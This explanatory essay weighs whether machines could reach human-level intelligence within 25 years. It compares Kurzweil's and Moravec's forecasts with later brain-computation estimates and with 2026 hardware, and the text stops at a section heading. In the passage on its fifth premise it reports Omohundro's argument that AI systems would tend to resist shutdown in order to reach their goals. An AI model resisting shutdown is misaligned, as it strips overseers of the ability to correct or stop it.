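# Could machines reach human-level independent and creative thought within a quarter century?

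## The forecast and what its words mean

Human-level machine intelligence is the ability of a machine to do intellectual work as well as a capable person across nearly all fields. Since the 1950s, computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have predicted when it will arrive. One of the best-known forecasts comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who led the teams behind early text-to-speech and character-recognition machines. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he wrote that "within a quarter of a century" machines would show the full range of human intellect, emotions and skills, including musical and other creative aptitudes. As steps toward this, he predicted that a $1,000 computer would at least match the processing power of the human brain by around 2020, and that people would have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029.

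The deadline for Kurzweil's forecast depends on when he wrote the sentence. An editor's note on the web copy gives 2008 as the year of first printing, which would put the deadline in 2033. The note is weak evidence, because an identical one appears on the web copy of *Rise of the Robots* (2008), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Scientific American had already published in December 1999. Some of Kurzweil's material is probably that old too, since the same examples of brain implants appear in his *The Web Within Us* (1999). If the quarter-century sentence also dates from 1999, its deadline passed in 2024. But a 1999 printing is unconfirmed, and the present text must be later, because Kurzweil cites his "recent" book *The Singularity Is Near*, which came out in 2005. This wording therefore probably dates from between 2005 and 2008, which puts the deadline between 2030 and 2033.

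Kurzweil's target date has hardly moved as it has come closer, so his forecast can be checked. In *The Virtual Thomas Edison*, Kurzweil (2000) expected machines as intelligent as people within three decades, which also means about 2030. The publisher's blurb for a much later book of his still has AI exceeding human intelligence by the end of the 2020s.

Earlier forecasts have missed their deadlines. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) begins its survey of them with the British mathematician Alan Turing. He estimated in 1950 that by 2000 a computer would pass for human with about 30 per cent of questioners in a short typed conversation, but no program had managed this in open conversation by then. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 they could do only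 a few narrow kinds of it. Also in 1965, the statistician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that the twentieth century would see an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that outdoes every person at every intellectual activity, but the century ended without one. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, predicted in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation, but it was still unsolved in the 1990s. A new quarter-century forecast made in 2026 has a deadline of 2051.

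### What the machine would have to do

Armstrong and Sotala recommend reducing a forecast to claims about behaviour before judging it. They argue that whether people can build such a machine, when, and whether it will be dangerous all depend on what it does, and that observers who disagree about everything else can still agree on whether a machine has done something. Part of Kurzweil's forecast needs to be reduced in this way. He expected machines to "claim to have feelings" and to be very convincing about it, which an observer can check separately from whether the feelings are real.

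His wording is also broader than human-level machine intelligence as defined above, because it includes emotions and physical movement. A machine that could prove theorems, write law and run a laboratory by e-mail, but couldn't walk across the room, would fall short of his forecast but go most of the way towards meeting the narrower one. Armstrong and Sotala use the narrower sense, which requires only cognitive performance comparable to a person's.

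Creative thought means producing ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. A student who works out a known proof without having seen it has had an idea that is new to her, while the mathematician who first found the proof had one that was new to history. A machine could have many ideas that are new to it and none that are new to history, so anyone who claims that machines are creative has to specify which sense of "new" they mean.

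A machine thinks independently to the extent that it, rather than a person, chooses the methods, goals and problems and judges the results. It can be creative without being independent, as Kurzweil's examples from 2000 show. Engineers at General Electric were using genetic algorithms to design jet engines. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of candidate designs, scores each one, discards the poor ones, and combines and varies the good ones to make the next generation. According to Kurzweil, this produced better designs than unaided human designers did, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the designs. Kurzweil used such methods in his own inventing and reported that he still felt in charge, with the programs feeling like more powerful tools. He expected machines to become more independent in stages. By 2020, he thought, they would follow trends, spot market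 opportunities on their own and bring people suggested designs. Machines would then be choosing problems, but people would still be testing the products and judging which were good.

Consciousness is a separate question. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. Searle concludes that running a program does not by itself produce understanding. Armstrong and Sotala point out that his argument would still hold if a machine behaved exactly like a human, so it can't settle a forecast about what machines will do. Kurzweil himself accepts that no objective test can determine whether a machine is conscious.

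### How forecasters measure computing

Older forecasts give computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers or storing a result. Moravec's figure for a robot brain that begins to rival human intelligence is 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

Newer work counts floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s (operations per second) measures speed. A computer that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. MIPS and FLOP/s don't convert cleanly, because many instructions involve no arithmetic and a single instruction on a modern chip can perform many arithmetic operations. Comparisons between a forecast from the 1990s and a machine of the 2020s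 are therefore rough.

Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, who noticed in the mid-1960s that engineers were doubling the density of transistors on a chip every 12 months. In the mid-1970s he revised the doubling time to about 24 months. The quarter-century forecast depends instead on price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, which can also rise for reasons other than density, such as better chip design or cheaper manufacture. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 machines from across the twentieth century for his Scientific American article. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He expected Moore's law to run out around 2019 but price-performance to keep rising through chips with thousands of stacked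 layers, optical computing and other new designs.

A 25-year forecast depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. Price-performance grows about 34-million-fold in that time if it doubles every year, but only about 5,800-fold if it doubles every two years. Two forecasters who agree about the brain and today's computers can still reach dates decades apart because one has extended the fast trend and the other the slow one.

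Kurzweil's dates for hardware don't account for the difference between training an AI model and running it. Present-day models must be trained before anyone can use them. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures the errors and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, repeating this a vast number of times. The total number of operations, measured in FLOP, is the training compute. Running the finished model requires enough speed, measured in FLOP/s, to produce answers at a useful rate.

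A computer with the processing power of a brain could be fast enough to run a human-level model but far too slow to train one. Suppose, with round numbers, that a computer equals the brain at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and that training the model takes 10²⁵ FLOP. The training would take a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Even if a $1,000 computer with that power arrived on schedule, its owner would need many of them working together, or a model that someone else had trained.

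### Five premises

Experts on AI often argue past each other. Armstrong and Sotala suggest breaking a forecast into its assumptions, including those its author made without noticing, until it's clear which one the parties dispute. The popular case for human-level machines within 25 years rests on five assumptions. Any one of them could be false even if the others are true, and each has its own opponents.

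1. *The brain's work equals some amount of computing.* Kurzweil put a number on it by scaling up from brain regions that researchers had already simulated. The most thorough opponents deny that any number would do, because they think the mind does something that no computer can. The philosopher John Lucas argued this in 1961 from Gödel's theorem, by which any consistent formal system that contains arithmetic also contains a statement that it cannot prove. People, Lucas held, can see that the statement is true, so people are not such systems. Armstrong and Sotala find a hidden assumption in this, namely that a real program on a real machine would behave more like an ideal system that proves everything provable than like a person, who is often inconsistent and gets by all the same. Nor, they add, has anyone written down the equivalent statement for a human being to see whether people would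 recognise it as true. A milder group of critics accepts that the brain computes and thinks that the published numbers are badly off. Their objection changes the date and leaves the possibility alone.

2. *Hardware will reach that amount by a given date.* Those who reject this premise expect physics or money to stop the growth first. Much depends on whether the forecaster has a reason for the trend or has only a trend. Armstrong and Sotala class Moore's law as a non-causal model, a pattern that people extend without an account of what drives it, though they grant that its record is strong. Kurzweil does offer a cause, which he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns: an evolutionary process uses its past achievements to make further ones, so it speeds up, and the resources it needs are essentially without limit. That last claim carries most of the weight and gets very little argument. Of a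 similar law in Kurzweil's 1999 book, Armstrong and Sotala remark that the main evidence for its accuracy is Kurzweil's own expertise.

3. *Software will follow hardware.* It would be unfair to say that Kurzweil confused the two. He called processing power "necessary but not sufficient" and thought that software mattered more. What he had was a bridge between them. Faster computers make for sharper brain scans; sharper scans would give researchers a complete map of the relevant features of the brain by the third decade of the century; and engineers would then rebuild the design in advanced neural computers. On this account the software keeps to the hardware's timetable, because growth in computing drives the scanning. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge leaned on hardware in a more cautious way. In *Technological Singularity*, he expected critics of machine intelligence to enjoy good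 press for some time, since success was unlikely before hardware as powerful as a brain existed. This helps to explain why believers in the hardware argument were untroubled by the failures of the 1960s and 1970s: on their view the computers had been much too weak for the attempt to count. The opponents here think that an idea is missing and that no quantity of hardware will supply it. The physicist David Deutsch, for instance, argued in 2012 that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

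4. *The result will include creativity and independence.* A person can grant everything so far and still expect machines that are superb at set tasks while people go on supplying the questions and the taste. This is the view of machines as tools, and it's close to how Kurzweil described his own working life in 2000. He thought the condition temporary and his opponents think it lasting, so the disagreement is over whether the last steps, from solving problems to finding and judging them, are more of the same or something different in kind.

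5. *People can trust such machines with dangerous work because the machines do not fear death.* This belongs to the wider popular case and not to Kurzweil, whose article contains nothing about dangerous work. It even sits badly with his forecast. A machine with the full range of human emotions would presumably have fear among them, or at least act as if it did. Kurzweil also asked in his 2000 essay how anyone could be sure that intelligent robots would remain faithful servants, and he looked for the answer in ethical standards, technical defences and law enforcement. The camp that rejects this premise consists largely of AI safety researchers. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that AI systems of very different designs would tend towards certain potentially dangerous behaviours, and resisting shutdown is one of them, because a machine that somebody has switched off cannot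 reach its goal. The name for this is instrumental self-preservation, and it requires no fear at all.

Because the argument needs all five premises, moderate doubts about each add up quickly. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, granted the ones before it, should give all five together about 33 per cent. The conclusion could be more likely than that, because it can be true even if a premise is false. If Kurzweil's number for the brain is a thousand times too low, his reasoning about 2020 is wrong, but programmers might still find methods that do the same intellectual work with far less computing than the brain uses, and human-level machines could still arrive on time.

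## The case from hardware that matches the brain

Hans Moravec worked on a seeing robot at Stanford in the 1970s and became convinced that AI researchers needed more computing power. Each picture from the robot's camera had a million points. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalled that the laboratory's computer took seconds to access every point, minutes to find a few extended patterns and hours to match the views from two eyes. Human vision does vastly more in a tenth of a second. John McCarthy, who had founded the laboratory, believed that existing computers lacked only the right programs. Moravec thought they were about a million times too slow, and he spent the next two decades refining that estimate and working out when engineers would build computers that were fast enough.

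### From the retina to the whole brain

To convert brain tissue into computing power, Moravec needed a part of the nervous system whose job a computer could already do. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out the conversion. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain, and each one reports on edges and movement in its own small patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in comparable video. A computer that does the retina's work therefore needs:

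1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

In his 1999 article for Scientific American, Moravec scaled by weight instead. The brain weighs about 1,500 grams, 75,000 times as much as the retina's image-processing circuitry (about 0.02 grams), and he rounded the resulting estimate to the same 100 million MIPS.

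Moravec's figure is for efficient programs that do the brain's job, and it is far too low for a simulation of the brain's cells. Spread over 100 billion neurons, it allows each one only 1,000 instructions a second, while a real neuron can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in that time. Moravec had in mind programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together. An advantage of this approach is that nobody needs to know how neurons work. A reader, Paul Hughes, objected that tiny structures inside each neuron might be computing too, and that the estimate could be at least a hundred times too low. Moravec replied that he had compared the whole retina with a program that gives similar results, so the comparison already included whatever went on inside the cells. This reply works as long as the program does everything the retina does.

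Moravec also estimated the brain's memory. If each of its 100 trillion synapses (the junctions between neurons) stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS. Computers had kept roughly that ratio throughout their history, and he took the match as a sign that both estimates were about right.

Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match that speed. That is 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with 1/30 efficiency, which would make the two figures consistent.

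This check is weaker than it looks because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and 1/30 is just the value that makes the numbers agree. An efficiency of 1/3 would make the estimate of the brain's power ten times smaller, and 1/300 would make it ten times larger. The estimate also depends on how good the chess program is. In 2006, Deep Fritz beat world champion Vladimir Kramnik on a desktop computer while examining about 8 million positions a second. Human brains had not changed, but if Moravec had used that match, the machine's side of his comparison would have been 25 times smaller.

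### Thirty years at one MIPS

By Moravec's own reckoning, computers had barely matched insects after half a century of AI research, and many long-serving researchers expected human-level machines to take centuries. His explanation for the slow start is the best part of his case. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers kept running their programs at about 1 MIPS because their budgets fell as fast as the price of computing. According to *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), researchers had $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, when American defence money was plentiful after Sputnik. They had $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. In 1990 a $1,000 personal computer supplied 1 MIPS, and there was no cheaper class of machine to move to. The power available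 to an AI program then began to double every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998.

Programs could do more as computing power increased. At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line on the ground. At 10 MIPS it could track a complicated grey patch, which is enough to guide a missile, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Good print-reading programs of the late 1980s ran at 10 MIPS and relied on feature detectors that programmers had built by hand, while those that ran at over 100 MIPS could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Moravec expected learning to matter more as computers grew faster, because programmers can't tune programs with so many adjustable settings by hand.

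Chess was close to a natural experiment, because it escaped the freeze. Computer companies had lent chess programmers their best machines since 1960 for publicity, and chess programs improved steadily during the decades when the rest of the field stood still. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. Dettmers (2015) gives a later example from deep learning, the method behind most current AI. Solid ideas from the 1990s were unworkable on the computers of the time, and progress was rapid once researchers could run them on graphics processors.

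### The exchange of 1998

The journal that published Moravec's paper also printed readers' objections and his replies. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned the link between computing power and progress. He pointed out that many AI researchers had long avoided chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because they expected slow processors to hold them back. They had chosen problems where they thought the shortage was of knowledge, and they attributed their slow progress to the amount of knowledge the programs needed. If they were right, faster processors would help them little, and Moravec had taken his trend from the fields most likely to show one.

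Moravec answered that McCarthy and other founders of the field had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by copying only the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that most of people's intuitive skill is unconscious and requires trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether Moravec therefore accepted that acquiring this knowledge might take longer than developing the hardware. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers were given an enormous amount of computing power overnight, but maintained that under current circumstances computing power determined the rate of progress.

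Hanson had also asked why, if computing power was what mattered, the field should not dismiss most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec calculated that giving all the equipment to 1 per cent of laboratories would have multiplied their computing power by 100, putting them about seven years ahead, but he thought the political fallout would have cut the field's funding by 90 per cent. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's logic, progress would still have been faster.

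Moravec then built a small model in which a thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each, the cost of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. Their computers become powerful enough in year 20. If ten researchers have supercomputers instead, they reach that power in year 14. But Moravec didn't believe ten people could develop human-level AI by then. He wrote that AI would take a lot of trial and error, and that many contributions required luck, which "depends on having enough lottery tickets".

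This concedes a good deal, because if progress requires a certain number of trials as well as enough hardware, the hardware's arrival sets only the earliest date for the machine, at least for programs no more efficient than the ones Moravec assumed. Hanson asked how many trials the work would take, what each would cost, and how the number of trials depended on the number of researchers. Moravec had only an upper bound from biology. Evolution had produced human intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", failures included, and engineers had already covered a lot of the same ground. That suggests the search is finite but doesn't indicate when it would end.

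Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence, raised a related doubt. The "fifth generation" computer project of the 1980s had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second, but little had come of it. He argued that machines needed the right structure as well as speed. Moravec asked in return whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is about 1,000 times smaller than a person's, while AI researchers had been working with computers that he put at 100 million times too weak. This is a good answer to anyone who thought the early failures proved the ideas wrong, but it doesn't address how long it would take to find the right structure once computers are powerful enough.

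Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, questioned the brain estimate itself. Writing about a week before Hanson, he warned that the retina is flat, highly optimised and fairly uniform, whereas the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) is a dense three-dimensional network that may do significantly more computing. He then offered two calculations, one of which contains an error. The brain has 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons and the retina about 10⁸, which makes the brain 1,000 to 10,000 times larger by neuron count. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small. But Moravec had multiplied by 100,000, so using Sandberg's smaller ratio lowers the estimate, to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS.

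Sandberg's other calculation does support a higher figure. He divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of roughly 100 neurons each and assumed that each column connects to about 1 per cent of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links. If each link carries 100 pulses a second, there are 10¹⁶ events a second. At one instruction per event, matching the brain would take 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's number.

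Moravec rejected counting either neurons or pulses. Evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so he expected it to maximize computing per unit of volume, not per neuron. He dismissed the pulse count because the final computation mattered, "not the fuss in doing it". He admitted that the retina might do more or less computing for its volume than the rest of the brain. It might do more because vision is so important and the tissue has to be thin and transparent, or less because the rest of the brain, free of that constraint, might have evolved better designs.

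Moravec's own estimates of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold in about 25 years, which shows how much they depend on such choices. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the early 1970s he counted switching operations in the brain and got about 10¹² operations a second. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

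### Kurzweil's and Carlsmith's estimates

Kurzweil's estimate is 200 times Moravec's. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In his article for Scientific American, he expected a $1,000 computer to reach this figure by around 2020. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he thought 10¹⁶ would be enough to reproduce the brain's functions.

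The most thorough survey of the question came from Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), he consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task that a brain can do, given the right software. He distinguished this from the minimum needed, which could be lower.

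Carlsmith gave most weight to a count of the brain's signals, which he called the mechanistic method. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thought each neuron most plausibly fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total lies between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He judged that the computation that determines when neurons fire would fit within the same range, and that learning plausibly would too. Other processes, such as slow chemical signals, might matter to the brain without adding much to the computation required.

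Kurzweil and Carlsmith start from similar numbers of connections, but Kurzweil allowed 200 calculations a second for each one, while Carlsmith assumes that each carries at most one signal a second. With Carlsmith's firing rates and one operation per signal, Kurzweil's 10¹⁴ connections would need only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is no more than Moravec's figure.

Moravec's approach of scaling up from a part that computers can imitate is what Carlsmith calls the functional method. Carlsmith objected that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. It can also anticipate motion, signal that something expected is missing, and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's estimate for the retina, though Carlsmith was very unsure of these numbers and suspected that the networks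 were inefficient. Scaling from the retina to the whole brain adds more uncertainty, because the multiplier ranges from 10³ to 10⁶ depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. With that range, Moravec's retina figure gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain, and the neural network figures give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

Carlsmith tried the same method on the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. An efficient image-recognition network used about 10⁹ operations per picture, so processing ten pictures a second takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To scale this up to the whole brain, he had to guess what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computing the network would need to match a person. His guesses, which he called "very made-up", gave a range of 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain.

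The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the brain's computation. Landauer's principle says that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the operations of ordinary computers erase bits. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ such operations a second. The bound isn't strict, because the brain may compute in ways that don't resemble these operations, but most of Carlsmith's evidence pointed to a figure well below it.

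The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly. One loose estimate along these lines was 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, and another was 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform the brain's tasks, and he gave a probability below 10 per cent that they require more than 10²¹. He stressed that the science was very far from settled. Dettmers is among those who gave much higher estimates. He put the figure at 10²¹ or more, and took this as a reason to expect no machine superintelligence this century. His estimate counts a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch of the same neuron. Since most synapses are nowhere near most branches, a program could add up the effects on each branch and pass on only the totals, using a small fraction of the computation.

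Moravec derived his estimate from a few square centimetres of retinal tissue, but it has held up well and lies within a factor of ten of Carlsmith's central figure. The agreement is partly luck, because Carlsmith thought the retina did much more than Moravec had allowed for.

### How far an error moves the date

An error in the brain estimate moves the forecast date less than one might expect, because hardware improves by repeated doubling. A hundredfold error takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings to make up. That is about seven years if price-performance doubles every year, which is why Moravec could be relaxed about Sandberg's objection. If price-performance doubles only every 2.5 years, the delay is about 17 years. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is a ten-thousandfold spread, which moves the date by 13 years at the faster rate and by 33 at the slower one, longer than the whole quarter-century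 window.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, turned this into a formula:

T = log_R (H / C)

T is the number of years until hardware matches the brain for what a human worker costs. H is the speed per dollar needed for that match, C is the speed per dollar of current hardware, and R is the factor by which speed per dollar grows each year.

To find H, the researchers estimated the brain's speed at 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, using a measure of communication as a proxy for computing. They assumed that a worker costs about $100 an hour and that a computer lasts about three years. Hiring a worker around the clock for three years would cost $2.6 million, so a computer as fast as the brain competes with people once its price falls to that level. H is therefore 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. For C, they used the performance of cheap 2017 hardware, 0.3 to 30 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar.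 For R, they used 1.16 to 1.78, because prices had recently been falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years but had fallen tenfold every four years over the longer term.

The result ranges from −14 to 41 years, or from about 2003 to 2058 counting from 2017. Both ends use the slow growth rate. With the fast rate, the least favourable values of H and C give about ten years instead of 41, so the trend in prices matters at least as much as the size of the brain. Given this uncertainty, AI Impacts estimated a 30 per cent chance that human-level hardware had already arrived, a 45 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25 per cent chance that it would arrive later.

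Using a price of $2.6 million instead of Moravec and Kurzweil's $1,000 makes a large difference to the predicted date by itself. Moravec argued that human-like machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, "say" $1,000 for the brain. Grace (2015), who worked on AI Impacts, found this argument hard to follow. A $1,000 brain that worked 40-hour weeks for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour, and it could earn several hundred times that. She thought somebody would build such a brain by the time it cost $1 million, which brings the date forward by more than a decade.

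Grace also used the relationship between MIPS and FLOP/s in past computers to convert Moravec's 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. She found that this much computing cost around $3 an hour in 2015. She observed that if Moravec was right about the brain and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ would have cost $1,000 an hour, and detailed simulations of a brain's cells and chemistry between $100,000 and $1 trillion an hour.

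### What Moravec predicted for 2010, the 2020s and 2050

Moravec gave separate dates for the hardware and for human-level AI. He expected the largest supercomputers to be more than powerful enough to match a brain around 2008, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do, when physicists needed it for problems that nothing else could solve. For 2010 he predicted only person-sized robots with abilities like a lizard's, which could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish.

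His 1998 paper predicted that cheap computers suitable for human-like robots would appear in the 2020s, and that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. In 2004 he repeated the second date, giving "about 2030" for a $1,000 machine.

Moravec expected the robots themselves to come later. In the preface to his 1998 book, he described four generations of robot about a decade apart, with the abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a person. He expected human-like competence in $1,000 computers in forty years, or about 2038. In his *Scientific American* article, he gave 2040 as the date for a freely moving machine with a person's intellectual abilities. The article's subtitle has robot brains starting to rival human intelligence by 2050, but in the text Moravec expected them to surpass it "well before 2050". Moravec (2003) also gave "before 2050".

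Scientific American's record shows that Moravec's line about 2050 dates from the December 1999 issue. That version of his article allowed 30 or 40 years for computers to close the gap with the brain, which ends between 2029 and 2039. The 2008 update allowed 20 or 30 years, which ends between 2028 and 2038. Grace, citing the update, wrote that Moravec had lengthened his forecast by 2009, but the two versions give nearly the same dates.

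Moravec's earlier forecasts had varied a good deal. In 1978 he argued that a crash programme costing billions of dollars might produce human-like performance in as little as ten years. He later estimated twenty years with multimillion-dollar computers, and in 1988 he estimated forty years with $10,000 personal computers. The early dates depended on spending that never happened, and his forecasts became fairly stable after he dropped that assumption.

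The dates in the 1999 article are also more cautious than the trend it reports. Moravec wrote that price-performance was doubling every year, and at that rate a millionfold gap would take 20 years to close. His 30 or 40 years imply a doubling every 18 to 24 months. The laptops in the article's two editions support this slower rate. In 1999 he cited a $1,600 Apple laptop with more than 500 MIPS, and in the 2008 Scientific American text a $1,099 one with about 10,000. Speed per dollar had risen about 29-fold, or one doubling about every 21 months.

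### The hardware predictions against a processor of 2026

Moravec's supercomputer prediction came true on time. In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about ten times his figure for the brain. According to Carlsmith, the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost around $1 billion, performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by 2020.

A graphics card is a fair test of the $1,000 predictions because it is the cheapest way for a consumer to buy large amounts of computing power. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080 went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $999 and was still a current model in 2026. Its speed depends on numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise, and AI models tolerate a good deal of imprecision. According to Nvidia's specifications, the card's peak speed is about 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and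 about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ with 16-bit numbers. The table gives each speed as a share of the main estimates for the brain.

| Estimate of the brain | Operations a second | Card at 32 bits | Card at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, as converted by Grace | 3 × 10¹³ | 190% | 370% |
| Moravec, one instruction counted as one FLOP | 10¹⁴ | 56% | 110% |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 6% | 11% |
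| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The card has to be installed in a computer, which adds to the price. But American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so Moravec's $1,000 is equivalent to about $2,000 today, which would cover most of the price of both.

Kurzweil's prediction failed. In 2020 a V100, a processor for data centres, cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, by Carlsmith's figures. That is 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000, which is 2,000 times too little. Gaming cards were better value, but not by nearly enough to close that gap. In 2026 the RTX 5080 is still about 180 times too slow at 16 bits. At 4 bits it performs about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is still more than 20 times too slow. Closing the 180-fold gap would take about seven and a half doublings of price-performance, so a $1,000 machine would match Kurzweil's estimate for the brain around 2034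 if price-performance doubled every year, and around 2045 if it doubled every 2.5 years.

On speed, Moravec's prediction for the 2020s has roughly come true, a few years before his deadline. He described an instruction as roughly the work of adding two ten-digit numbers, which takes about 33 bits, so the 32-bit column is the fairer test of his prediction. By that measure, the card runs at between half and twice the speed he asked for. However, a graphics card reaches its peak only on large batches of similar arithmetic. Moravec had made a similar distinction for Deep Blue, which he credited with 3 million MIPS at chess and only a thousand at anything else. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who took part in the 1998 exchange, had suggested that the cheap machine might use reprogrammable special hardware instead of being a general-purpose computer. Moravec replied that the advantage of special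 hardware might be fleeting, but graphics processors went on to supply most of the growth.

He was far too hopeful about memory. He wanted 100 million megabytes along with 100 million MIPS, and the RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, about 6,000 times less. A home computer can store more on its disk, but the processor takes much longer to access it. Carlsmith also warned that tasks require other resources besides FLOP/s, including memory and fast access to it.

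At the AI Impacts price, though, $2.6 million would buy about 1,300 such cards, even with half the money spent on the computers around them. Their combined peak would be about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 16 bits, which is above both Kurzweil's estimate and the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. Hardware with the brain's speed is therefore probably already available for what a human worker costs, unless the brain needs far more computing than Carlsmith thought likely.

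Moravec's prediction for 2010 tests a smaller version of the idea that machines acquire human abilities when the hardware is ready, though none of this evidence tests the full idea. In 1999 he estimated that a lizard-like robot would need 5,000 MIPS. An ordinary home computer had about 10,000 by 2008, so the hardware came early, but the general-purpose household robot did not appear in 2010. In the updated article, Moravec had raised the requirement for the lizard to 20,000 MIPS and for a guppy from 1,000 to 10,000, but left the human figure unchanged. The guppy correction was reasonable, since his own ratio gives about 6,700 MIPS for the 0.1-gram brain he gave it. But it shows how easily a missed prediction can lead to a higher estimate of the hardware required.

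Moravec wrote in 1999 that if greater computing power doesn't lead to human-level abilities, people will some day find particular animal or human skills that robots can't match even after their computers equal the whole brain. Computers that cost about as much as a home machine have now reached his figure for the brain's speed, but most of them run software trained on far larger machines. Moravec expected this too. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's computer, that would process large sets of training examples and copy the results into every robot sold.

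## How much computing training takes, and how long its growth can last

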